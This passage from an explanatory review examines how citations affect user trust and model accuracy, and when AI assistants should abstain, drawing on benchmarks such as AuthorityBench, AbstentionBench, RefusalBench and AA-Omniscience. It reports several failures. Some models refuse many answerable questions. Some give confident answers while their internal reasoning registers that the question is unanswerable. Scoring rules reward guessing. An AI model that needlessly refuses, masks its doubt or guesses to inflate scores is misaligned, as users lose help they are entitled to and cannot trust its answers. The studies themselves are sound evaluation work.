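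The lower trust in random citations is puzzling too, because most participants never saw where the citations led. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). Trust in those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points to produce an average drop of 0.27. But the answers whose random citations participants had checked averaged 7.55, much less than one point below the average for cited answers. Much of the drop must have another cause, probably chance differences between the groups, which is a reason to be cautious about any effect of this size.

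Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Doubt may have led them to check, as Ding and colleagues expected, or what they saw may have lowered their trust. Participants who came across a random citation didn't trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

Some people checked much more than others. If everyone had been equally likely to check any given answer, about 64% of participants would have checked at least once in ten answers, but only 42% did. Moving the mouse over a citation number is a generous definition of checking. It can happen by accident, which may partly explain why 59 of the 101 people with five citations did it at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 people with one. It also shows only the page's address, so someone who did it still hadn't read the page.

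The experiment shows that people trust an answer a little more when it has links. It didn't record which answers were true, so it can't show that links lead people to believe false ones.

### Preferring the answer with more citations

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes from a public website where users ask their own questions, see answers from two unnamed models with web search side by side, and choose the one they prefer. The site gathered 12,652 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025.

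The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of pairs. It gives each language model a strength, and Miroyan and colleagues added terms for features of the answers. With one such feature, the chance that users prefer answer A to answer B is

$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \beta d)}}$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two language models, $d$ is the rescaled difference between their answers in a feature such as the number of citations, and $\beta$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, $\beta$ was 0.209, so between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in $d$ would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

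For about 800 conversations, an automated pipeline also compared each claim with the page linked to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no clear effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, and that the mere presence of links may influence them.

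This would be unsurprising if most users voted without opening the cited pages, since the two kinds of citation look the same until the pages are opened. But the researchers stress that their analysis is correlational. Users also preferred longer answers, with a coefficient of 0.334, and longer answers have room for more citations of every kind. An answer with several irrelevant links may therefore have won because it was more thorough. Citations also don't determine users' votes by themselves. Models that reason at length before answering did best on the site, yet they cited fewer sources than otherwise similar models.

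Users also slightly preferred answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, while answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. The losing answers suggest a sensible reason, which is that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for a specific question or too old for a question about current events. In one example, a user asking about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages, which were more up to date.

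A vote is also a weaker sign of belief than a trust rating, because someone can prefer the better-sourced of two answers and still doubt both.

### How often people open the links

Estimates of how often people open links vary widely, mostly because they count different things. In Pew Research Center data from March 2025, reported by Search Engine Roundtable, people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on just 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages with only ordinary results. People had links to click, since 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources.

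Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk found higher figures in a usability study. According to Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews*, 19% of searchers on phones and 7.4% on desktops clicked a citation. The median searcher scrolled only 30% down the overview, so many people won't have seen the links lower down.

The highest figures come from GWI, a consumer research firm. In its 2026 data, reported in Search Engine Journal's *What AI Overview Click Data Reveals About Consumer Search Behavior*, 50% of people who use AI search daily click through to a cited source. The share falls to 28% among people who use it between once a week and a few times a month, and to 14% among those who use it less often.

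Pew's 1% and GWI's 50% differ partly because Pew counted visits and GWI counted people. Someone who sees 70 summaries and has a 1% chance of opening a link each time has about an even chance of opening at least one. GWI also relies on surveys, and people may overstate how often they click.

Search Engine Land also reported more recent figures, up to February 2026, in which sites got clicks from about 2.1% of searches when an AI Overview cited them and about 0.9% when it didn't. These figures don't settle the question, because they include clicks on ordinary search results and Google may be more likely to cite sites that people would have visited anyway.

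None of these sources shows why people clicked. A reader may open a page to buy something or read more about the subject, without comparing it with the answer. A reader who ignores the links may already know the answer, or may not care much whether it's right. But if people open links on about 1% of visits, they will rarely discover that a cited page doesn't support a claim.

### When a model receives a claim with a citation

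The main experiment on models uses AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts that Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) introduced in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*. The prompts test how models respond to claims that already have a citation attached. The models don't search for or produce the citations, so the results don't show whether an assistant that cites its sources makes more mistakes.

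An earlier dataset, FalseCite, tested only false claims. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, gave three models false statements with and without an invented attribution, such as "According to the BBC". GPT-4o-mini corrected the unattributed statement that a Canadian filmmaker had created Darth Vader, naming George Lucas, an American. When the prompt attributed the statement to Associated Press analysts, the model agreed and called Lucas Canadian.

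| Model | No citation | Randomly chosen source | Source matched to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |

The table shows the share of replies that another model, GPT-4.1, judged to be hallucinated. The increases are large, but they may partly reflect how it judged them. GPT-4.1 correctly classified only 75.2% of examples in a separate test. It also could not look up sources. The researchers told it to judge the claim in such cases, but it marked at least one reply as hallucinated because the citation was implausible. This may help explain why randomly chosen sources, which are more often implausible, led to higher rates than matched ones. If the models had simply been trusting the source, believable sources should have misled them more.

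AuthorityBench improves on this by including true claims. Claims are true or false and citations are real or fabricated, which gives four combinations. The models also receive every claim without a citation, for comparison. The claims cover law, medicine, science and general knowledge. Each citation gives an author's name, a publication and a year, but no text from the source. The study uses "hallucination" to mean a factually wrong reply.

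The researchers ran three small models on the full set and four others on a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts. The table gives the rates for the sample.

| Model | Errors on true claims, no citation | Errors on true claims, fabricated citation | Errors on false claims, no citation | Effect of a fabricated citation on errors about false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 39.9% | Fell |
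| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 21.0% | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 17.0% | Fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 21.5% | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 42.2% | Rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% | No clear change |

The researchers calculated that fabricated citations raised errors on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points. The table implies slightly larger rises for three models, perhaps because the researchers compared those with the full set. Bigger or more capable models were not reliably more resistant. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models.

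### Do citations increase hallucination?

Khurana and colleagues conclude that any citation increases hallucination in every model. This holds only on average across true and false claims, where the effects went in opposite directions. For Llama, a fabricated citation raised errors on true claims by about 22 points and lowered errors on false claims by about 14, a net rise of about four points if both kinds of claim count equally. For Claude, errors rose by 15 points on true claims and fell by 6.5 on false ones, which also gives a net rise of about four. If the claims were mostly false, citations would reduce these models' errors.

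A model that deferred to citations would agree with cited claims more often, so it would make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. None of the seven models showed this pattern when the citation was fabricated, although the researchers describe the problem as a failure of reasoning under the pressure of authority. Llama, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude showed the reverse, as if the citation were evidence against the claim. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 made more errors on both kinds of claim. Deference may explain some of their extra errors on false claims, but those errors rose by at most about 4.6 points.

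Other results also suggest that the models were not deferring to authority. The prestige of the publication made no consistent difference, and an invented article in an obscure journal had about as much effect as one in *Nature*. The author's surname hardly mattered either. The position and wording of the citation mattered more. Prompts that began with "According to" and a source were usually among the most harmful, while those that gave only a name and year were the least harmful for six of the seven models.

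The wording may matter because it changes what the model is asked to judge. "According to Smith, water boils at 100 degrees" can mean that water boils at 100 degrees or that Smith says it does. If the citation is made up, the second statement is false, and a model can reasonably reject it.

Another model, Qwen3-8B, labelled each reply as a hallucination or not, using the correct answer and details of the source. When a true claim has a fabricated citation, a good reply might say that the claim is correct but that the cited article can't be found. With only two labels available, Qwen3-8B might count that doubt as an error. It might also penalise a model that accepts the true claim and repeats the fake reference as real. Either judgement would inflate the error rate in the condition that produced the headline result.

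The paper doesn't print the judge's instructions, so readers can't tell how the judge treated replies that question a reference. The researchers checked 1,500 replies by hand and report 90.7% agreement on the labels, but that doesn't show which replies denied a fact and which questioned a reference. Scoring the claim and the reference separately would show the difference.

The most striking figures are for general knowledge, where error rates on true claims with fabricated citations ranged from 35% to about 77%. The comparison with real citations is unreliable for this subject. The claims come from Wikipedia and have no scholarly references, so Khurana and colleagues filled in authors, publications and years from their collections for the other three subjects. A true statement about a pop group might therefore come with the details of a real but unrelated medical article. The researchers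 note these mismatches, but the general-knowledge results still can't show how models react to a genuine citation that fits the claim.

Mismatched citations also had a large effect on legal claims, where DeepSeek's error rate was 7.0% with a legal citation and 35.7% with one from another field. All seven models made more errors when the citation was mismatched, but the differences were smaller on other subjects, and the effect on Claude was very small.

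Khurana and colleagues also overstate their results when they write that the implications for retrieval-augmented generation are direct, since their prompts contain no retrieved text. They claim that every model did worst on true statements with fabricated citations, but in their own figures Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek both made more errors on false claims with no citation.

### Authority with text behind it

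Other researchers have given models text from a source, and their results look more like deference. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, compared language models on legal and medical tasks. Medical models reliably benefited from verified sources. Legal models had difficulty distinguishing useful retrieved citations from misleading ones, stayed too confident when the researchers altered the material, and responded to superficial formatting. Larger models were more prone to this. The researchers also found a tendency to accept false information from an authoritative source when it conflicted with what the model had learned in training.

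In AuthorityBench, by contrast, citations did the least harm in law. The two results are compatible, because recognising the style of a legal reference is much easier than working out whether a ruling is still in force or applies in a particular court. Molfetta and colleagues argue that this second task distinguishes law from medicine, where a well-supported finding doesn't depend on the jurisdiction.

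Models may also treat the user as an authority. *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that six widely used models tended to favour information from the user over retrieved text, even when the user was wrong. In both FalseCite and AuthorityBench, the claim and its citation arrive in the user's message, so a model that accepts a false claim may be agreeing with the user as much as with the source.

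Some attention to authority is useful. A separate benchmark with the same name, *AuthorityBench* (2026), tests whether models can judge how authoritative a web source is. Using those judgements to filter retrieved pages made answers considerably more accurate. The models judged authority less well when they could see the page's text.

### Where the comparison between readers and models fails

Citations can influence both users and models without giving any information about the claim. Irrelevant links increased users' preference for an answer almost as much as supporting ones did, and references that didn't exist affected models' responses. Adding more citations or naming a more prestigious source often made little difference. Five citations didn't clearly increase trust more than one did, and a famous journal affected models no more than an obscure one.

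Links seem to make readers more trusting, but fabricated references made several models more sceptical. Readers can also open a link to check a claim, though they usually don't. The models in AuthorityBench had nothing to open, so they could only judge whether the reference looked plausible. An assistant with a search tool could look it up, but models with search did badly when researchers asked them to identify invalid references.

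The studies also measured different things. Ding and colleagues asked people how much they trusted an answer, and Miroyan and colleagues asked which answer they preferred. Neither tested whether readers could tell true claims from false ones, which AuthorityBench set out to measure in models. A comparable experiment would show people true and false answers, with and without links, and ask them whether each one is true. If links made people accept more of both, the effect on accuracy would depend on how many of the answers were false.

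## When should an assistant pause, and how often do current models do so?

An assistant should pause when a direct answer is too likely to be wrong or misleading. The acceptable risk depends on how serious an error would be. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models often answered when they should have paused, particularly when the question left out a fact they needed. Some also declined to answer questions when the supplied text contained the answer. Google's newest Gemini models seem to decline much more readily than Gemini 3 Pro when they lack a fact, at least in a test without search.

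### Situations that call for a pause

Suppose a dog owner writes that the vet prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone, a steroid, per kilogram of body weight, and asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar question to show why a model must sometimes hold back from answering. A model that answered anyway could take every sentence from a reliable source, such as a dosing table, and still give the dose for a dog of a different size.

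The other examples below are invented, and most again involve the fictional Tarn Bridge in Oldmere. In each one, a model could cite a page for every sentence of its reply and still be wrong to give that reply.

| Situation | Question | Reply with a source for every sentence | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known answer | Who designed the Tarn Bridge? (No record survives.) | "Ada Holt was county engineer in 1931. She designed two similar bridges." | Say that nobody knows, and mention Holt only as a possibility |
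| False premise | Why did Oldmere rename the bridge in 1990? (It didn't.) | "A new council took office in 1990. It renamed four streets." | Say that the bridge kept its name |
| Underspecified question | How long is the Tarn Bridge? (Another county has a bridge of the same name.) | "The Tarn Bridge is 210 metres long." | Ask which bridge the user means |
| Conflicting sources | How many workers died building it? (The council says three, a newspaper five.) | "Three workers died during construction." | Give both figures and say where each comes from |
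| Outdated source | Can my 15-tonne lorry cross? (The newest page found is from 2019.) | "The weight limit is 18 tonnes." | Look for a newer page, or give the limit with its date and a warning |
| Missing medical fact | How much prednisone should I give my dog? | "Prednisone is a steroid. At 5 mg per kilogram, a 20 kg dog gets 100 mg." | Ask what the dog weighs |
| Missing legal fact | How much notice must my landlord give me? | "Landlords must give two months' notice." (This is the law in another country.) | Ask where the user lives and what the lease says |

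The right response depends on who can supply the missing information. Nobody can say who designed the bridge, so the assistant has to leave that question open. A newer page might settle the weight limit, so it makes sense to search again. Only the owner knows what the dog weighs, so the assistant should ask her and work out the dose rather than reply "I don't know". It could also give a conditional answer by telling her to multiply the dog's weight in kilograms by five.

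Kirichenko and colleagues use "abstention" for all of these responses, including caveats and partial answers. Their list also covers questions that depend on personal opinion. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) adds questions that ask for a level of detail the source doesn't have. For instance, if a text gives two people's salaries, a model can cite both and average them, but the result isn't the average income in their city.

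### How sure does an assistant need to be?

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $k$ points and a pause scores 0. If $p$ is the chance that the answer is right, the average score for answering is

$p - (1 - p)k$

The assistant should answer only when this is greater than 0, the score for pausing. Rearranging the inequality gives the rule

$p > \frac{k}{1 + k}$

| Cost of a wrong answer ($k$) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
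|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

When $k$ is 0, a wrong answer scores the same as a pause, so even a wild guess is worth making. When $k$ is 1, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely right than wrong. When $k$ is 3, one wrong answer cancels out three right ones, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses points on average. An assistant may therefore need to respond differently to a request for a film recommendation and a request for a drug dose, even if it is equally sure of both answers.

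The rule assumes that every pause is worth nothing, which isn't quite true. If a pause is worth $v$ points, the threshold becomes

$p > \frac{k + v}{1 + k}$

Asking for the dog's weight might be worth 0.8, because the owner gets the right dose one message later. If $k$ is 1, the assistant should answer directly only when it is more than 90% sure. A refusal that wastes the user's time might be worth −0.2, which lowers the threshold to 40%. An assistant that can ask a useful question should therefore pause more often than one that can only decline.

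The rule also needs a reasonable estimate of $p$, and models are bad at providing one. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models how confident they were, the models gave the highest possible confidence for more than 73% of their responses, although only 40% to 69% were correct. The rule would never make an assistant pause on a response given the highest confidence, even if the response was wrong.

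### Does scoring teach models to guess?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of scoring models encourages them to guess. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else (the case where $k$ is 0), so a model that guesses sometimes gets a point it would have missed by saying "I don't know". The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, compare this to an exam in which students lose nothing by bluffing.

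Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. The first pauses on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Paused | Score, $k = 0$ | Score, $k = 1$ | Score, $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses when unsure | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −20 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the guessing model ranks higher even though 30 of its answers are false, so a developer who picks the version with the best score will choose it. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

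Instructing a model not to guess may have little effect. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They also argue that some false answers come from how models first learn from text, not only from scoring. A model has no pattern from which to work out a birthday that appears only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but they think the scoring discourages this. Search doesn't remove the problem, because right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

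Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question's instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. This is the same rule as above, with the penalty calculated from the threshold. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives 9. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3. They want this added to the main benchmarks because they expect developers to care more about those than about a separate hallucination test.

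But a penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model has some sign that it may be wrong. A model that hasn't noticed that the dog's weight is missing may be completely sure that the dog needs 100 milligrams, and it will give that answer whatever the penalty. Kalai and colleagues accept that their theory leaves out cases like this, and give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets a correct answer about mobile phones. Most benchmark questions also have a right answer, so a model trained on them with penalties would learn to decline hard questions but get little practice at asking for a missing fact.

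Some evidence fits the original argument. Kirichenko and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The working often expressed doubt, but the final answer was definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but don't indicate this in their answers. In these cases the model has a signal that something is wrong, and better scoring could plausibly get it to act on it.

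Other evidence fits the reply. Kirichenko and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The model became much worse at pausing on questions with missing context after the stage in which it learned from example answers. The researchers suspect that the examples contained too few such questions. A later stage, which rewarded correct answers that a program could check, reduced pausing again, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. New scoring rules would therefore probably do more to help models pause on questions about obscure facts than on questions that leave out personal ones.

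### How often models pause without documents to rely on

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that call for a pause. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of these by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. For example, a model might be asked how many apples are left without being told how many there were. Another model judged whether each response counted as a pause, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for a pause on which the tested model paused.

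Recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of unanswerable questions to almost zero on MediQ, a medical set whose title refers to models that ask questions. Models also persistently struggled with false premises and matters of opinion. Size hardly helped, as Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters paused about equally well on average. No model was best across all the sets.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that pausing fell by 24% on average. It fell even in maths and science, which reasoning training is meant to improve. The reasoning models often made up missing details and gave a definite answer. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its pausing stayed flat or got worse. Results were mixed when the researchers varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's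 o1, so the pattern may not hold for every model.

The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the only Gemini model among them was Gemini 1.5 Pro. The results describe models from that period, and current models may do better.

Of these benchmarks, MediQ, with its near-zero result, comes closest to testing clarifying questions. But *AbstentionBench* counts "I don't know", a caveat and a question to the user as equally good, so it can't show how often a model asks the right question. If a dog owner asks about a dose without giving the dog's weight, a model that says the dose "depends on several factors" gets the same credit as one that asks for the weight, even though the first response doesn't help her.

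### How often models pause with documents in hand

Muhamed and colleagues tested whether models detect flaws in a given text. They began with questions that strong models could answer from a supplied passage, then had language models introduce specific flaws into the question or the passage. For example, an edited passage might give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. The edits came in three strengths. After the mildest, a careful reader could still answer the question, so the model should answer too. After the other two, the model should refuse and choose the correct reason from a list of codes.

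Claude Sonnet 4 did best with a single document, with 73.0% of its refusals correct. On questions with several documents it managed 36.1%, and the best model there, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%. A model got no credit if it refused for the wrong reason, though for a user, a refusal with a slightly wrong explanation is still much better than a false answer. Models tended to give "missing information" as the reason, whatever the flaw was.

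GPT-4o erred in the opposite direction, missing only 4.3% of the cases that called for a refusal but refusing more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Across models, those that missed fewer refusals tended to decline more answerable questions, with a correlation of −0.78. GPT-4o would probably refuse fewer answerable questions in ordinary use, because the ones in this test had all been edited to introduce mild doubt and the prompt listed reasons to refuse. In *AbstentionBench*, where the prompt had no such list, models were generally right when they paused.

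Models recognised missing information more easily than any other flaw in *RefusalBench*, yet missing facts caused some of their worst results in *AbstentionBench*. The tasks differ in how a model can notice the gap. If a question asks for a chief executive's name, the model can search the passage and find that the name isn't there. The dog owner's message doesn't mention weight at all, so the model has to realise by itself that the weight matters.

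*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) includes two Gemini models, which are missing from the list of leading models in *RefusalBench*. The researchers wrote 54 questions about fictional companies and people, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and supplied documents containing the answers. They then asked the same questions with the relevant documents removed, and added six with contradictory or incomplete documents. They instructed the models to say so if the evidence was missing, and tested each model in Japanese and English.

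| Model | Handled the 60 flawed cases correctly (Japanese / English) | Declined answerable questions (Japanese / English) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% / 96.7% | 14.8% / 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 90.0% / 93.3% | 3.7% / 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 88.3% | 0.0% / 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7% / 88.3% | 7.4% / 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% / 83.3% | 20.4% / 22.2% |

Averaged over both languages, Claude declined 25.9% of the questions it could have answered from the documents, compared with 6.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that declines often doesn't necessarily decline the right questions. Llama turned down about a fifth of the answerable questions and still answered many that it should have declined, probably because it had trouble understanding the documents.

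Whether Claude or Gemini 2.5 Pro did better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. In English, Claude failed on 2 of the 60 flawed cases and Gemini on 7, but Claude also declined 20 answerable questions and Gemini only 5. Compared with Gemini, Claude avoided 5 bad answers and gave up 15 possible good ones, so on these figures its caution is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 3 times the reward for a correct one. In Japanese, it avoided 9 bad answers and gave up 8 good ones, so the break-even penalty is about 0.9 times the reward. This assumes that the models would have correctly answered the answerable questions they declined, which favors Gemini slightly. The difference between the two languages also shows how much results can vary on a test with 114 questions.

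Just over half of the questions in *LIT-RAGBench* call for a pause, but such cases may be rarer in daily use. If a company's search tool finds the right documents nine times out of ten, needless refusals will matter more than they do in the benchmark.

### What Gemini does when it doesn't know

The most recent figures for Gemini come from Artificial Analysis's Omniscience test. Artificial Analysis used a language model to generate 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources in six broad fields. The models have no search tool, so they must rely on what they learned in training. The main score, the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. It adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. In the terms used above, $k$ is 1, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

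The test also reports a hallucination rate, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define as the proportion of incorrect guesses when a model doesn't know the answer. In practice, this is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't answer correctly:

$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{declined}}$

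The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes it as wrong answers divided by all answers. That can't be right, because the article gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which would add up to more than 100%. The model failed to answer 46% of the questions correctly, and 88% of those failures were wrong answers. So it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly and declined only about 6%.

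A low hallucination rate alone doesn't make a model useful, because a model that declines every question it can't answer has a rate of 0%, however few it can answer. The index only partly corrects for this. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score zero, which would have ranked fifth when the test appeared in November 2025. Only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

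Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was hardly more accurate than its predecessor, scoring 55% in Artificial Analysis results from early 2026. But The Decoder reported that its hallucination rate fell by 38 points. If that comparison was with Gemini 3 Pro, the new rate would be about 50%, and the model would have declined to answer about 22% of all questions, roughly four times as many as its predecessor.

Two newer models have continued in that direction. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. Gemini 4 Carbon followed about a month later and leads the latest results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page with an index score of 54, compared with 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

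| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | about 40% | about 6% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | about 22% | about 22% | about 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54–66% | at most 12% | at least 22% | 54 |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published ones. Carbon's accuracy must be at least 54%, because wrong answers can only lower the index, and it can't exceed 66%, the third-highest accuracy on the page. The last two models were tested on version 1.1, so comparisons with the earlier Gemini models are rough.

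Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than any other model on the page, and it would beat Carbon if errors weren't penalized. Carbon ranks higher because it gives fewer wrong answers. This reversal under different scoring is what Kalai and colleagues' argument implies. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Fable would score about 2 and Carbon at least 30.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), a news article, gives a more exact figure for Carbon, which should be treated with caution. It reports that 4.2% is the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. That figure is consistent with the index score and would mean that Carbon got about 56% of the questions right and 2% wrong, and declined the remaining 42%. However, Artificial Analysis's page lists Argon as the model with the lowest hallucination rate overall.

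Even if the 4.2% figure is correct, it doesn't describe the answers most people get from Google. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google is offering Carbon to cyber defenders first, and Argon also started with selected users. The test covers only factual recall, not whether Carbon corrects a false premise or asks what the dog weighs. A model may also decline less often when it has search results.

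### When Google withholds an AI Overview

Google can also pause by showing ordinary search results without an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues, whose audit of overviews supplied the figures on unsupported claims, quote Google as saying that an overview should add something to the ordinary results and that its systems should have high confidence in the overview's quality. Google also says it holds back on sensitive, explicit, dangerous or rapidly evolving topics. It doesn't publish the thresholds or say which topics count.

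When Google withholds an overview, the user still has the ordinary search results. Withholding is therefore worth more than 0 in the formula with $v$, so Google should require more confidence before showing an overview than a chatbot needs before answering.

Most missing overviews probably aren't pauses. Someone who types the name of a football team may just want the score, and Google may see no use for a summary. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of questions, which is a better guide to how often Google pauses. The rate was 84.3% for questions beginning with "how" and 73.4% for "why", compared with 47.9% for "who" and 39.8% for "did". A false premise is also especially easy to hide in a "why" question, as with the closure of the Tarn Bridge.

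The rates also varied by topic. Overviews appeared for 7.5% of politics queries and 9.6% of law and government queries, which fits Google's stated caution. But they appeared for 26.6% of health queries, about twice the average for all queries. On April 2, 2026, the day of the Artemis II launch, the rate rose to 32.1%, even though a launch in progress is surely a rapidly evolving topic. Many of that day's searches may have been general questions about the mission, which Google could answer safely.

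If Google withheld overviews mainly where it expected them to be unreliable, topics with more overviews should have better-supported claims. Xu and colleagues found a weak correlation in that direction (0.313), but it was not statistically significant ($p = 0.192$). They describe how often overviews appear and how well their claims are supported as largely independent. But with only 19 topics, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

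A bigger obstacle to judging Google's choices from outside is that Xu and colleagues could check only the overviews that Google showed. Their data exclude any bad overviews that Google withheld, as well as any good ones it withheld by mistake. For seven queries, the code of the results page contained a message, hidden from the user, that no overview was available. Someone who sees only the ordinary results therefore can't tell whether Google withheld an answer because it might be wrong or never tried to generate one.

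## Why can having sources make a model less likely to pause?

A model with retrieved text can build an answer from it even when the text doesn't settle the question. In tests from 2024 to 2026, search usually helped models with answerable questions and often made them somewhat less likely to decline unanswerable ones. But in a test of 27 models, a single search made nearly all of them more likely to admit they had no answer, though further searches lowered that likelihood again in most cases. Of the proposed causes, training that rewards only correct answers has the most direct evidence.

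### What makes context sufficient

When an assistant with sources gives a false answer, either the search missed the necessary information or the model misused what the search found. To separate these failures, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient context for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

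One of their examples asks which country Ali lives in. The text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because that could be Paris, France, or Paris, Texas. If the text adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France.

Relevant text can still be insufficient. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a Google account of the same research, gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that explains what a 404 error means and lists the usual causes is closely related to the question, but it doesn't name the laboratory.

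Sufficiency also differs from support for a given answer. A support check, like the one in the audit of AI Overviews, tests whether the page implies a particular claim. A sufficiency check doesn't need an answer, so a system can run it before the model writes anything. Text can also be sufficient when the answer it gives is false, like the blog with the wrong opening year in the invented Tarn Bridge example.

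A single direct answer isn't always right, even when the context is sufficient. Suppose a user asks "What sport does Mia play?" and the text includes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues count this context as sufficient because it contains the answer for either woman. But the user hasn't specified which Mia they mean, so the assistant should give both answers or ask.

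### How five older models behaved with and without text

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and texts as sufficient or insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of these labels, so the researchers used it to label three larger sets. These were 452 FreshQA questions about facts that change over time, with pages chosen by hand, and 500 questions each from Musique and HotpotQA, many of which require combining several facts. Another automatic check then rated each model's response as correct, wrong or an abstention.

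| Model | Declined without retrieved text | Declined with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
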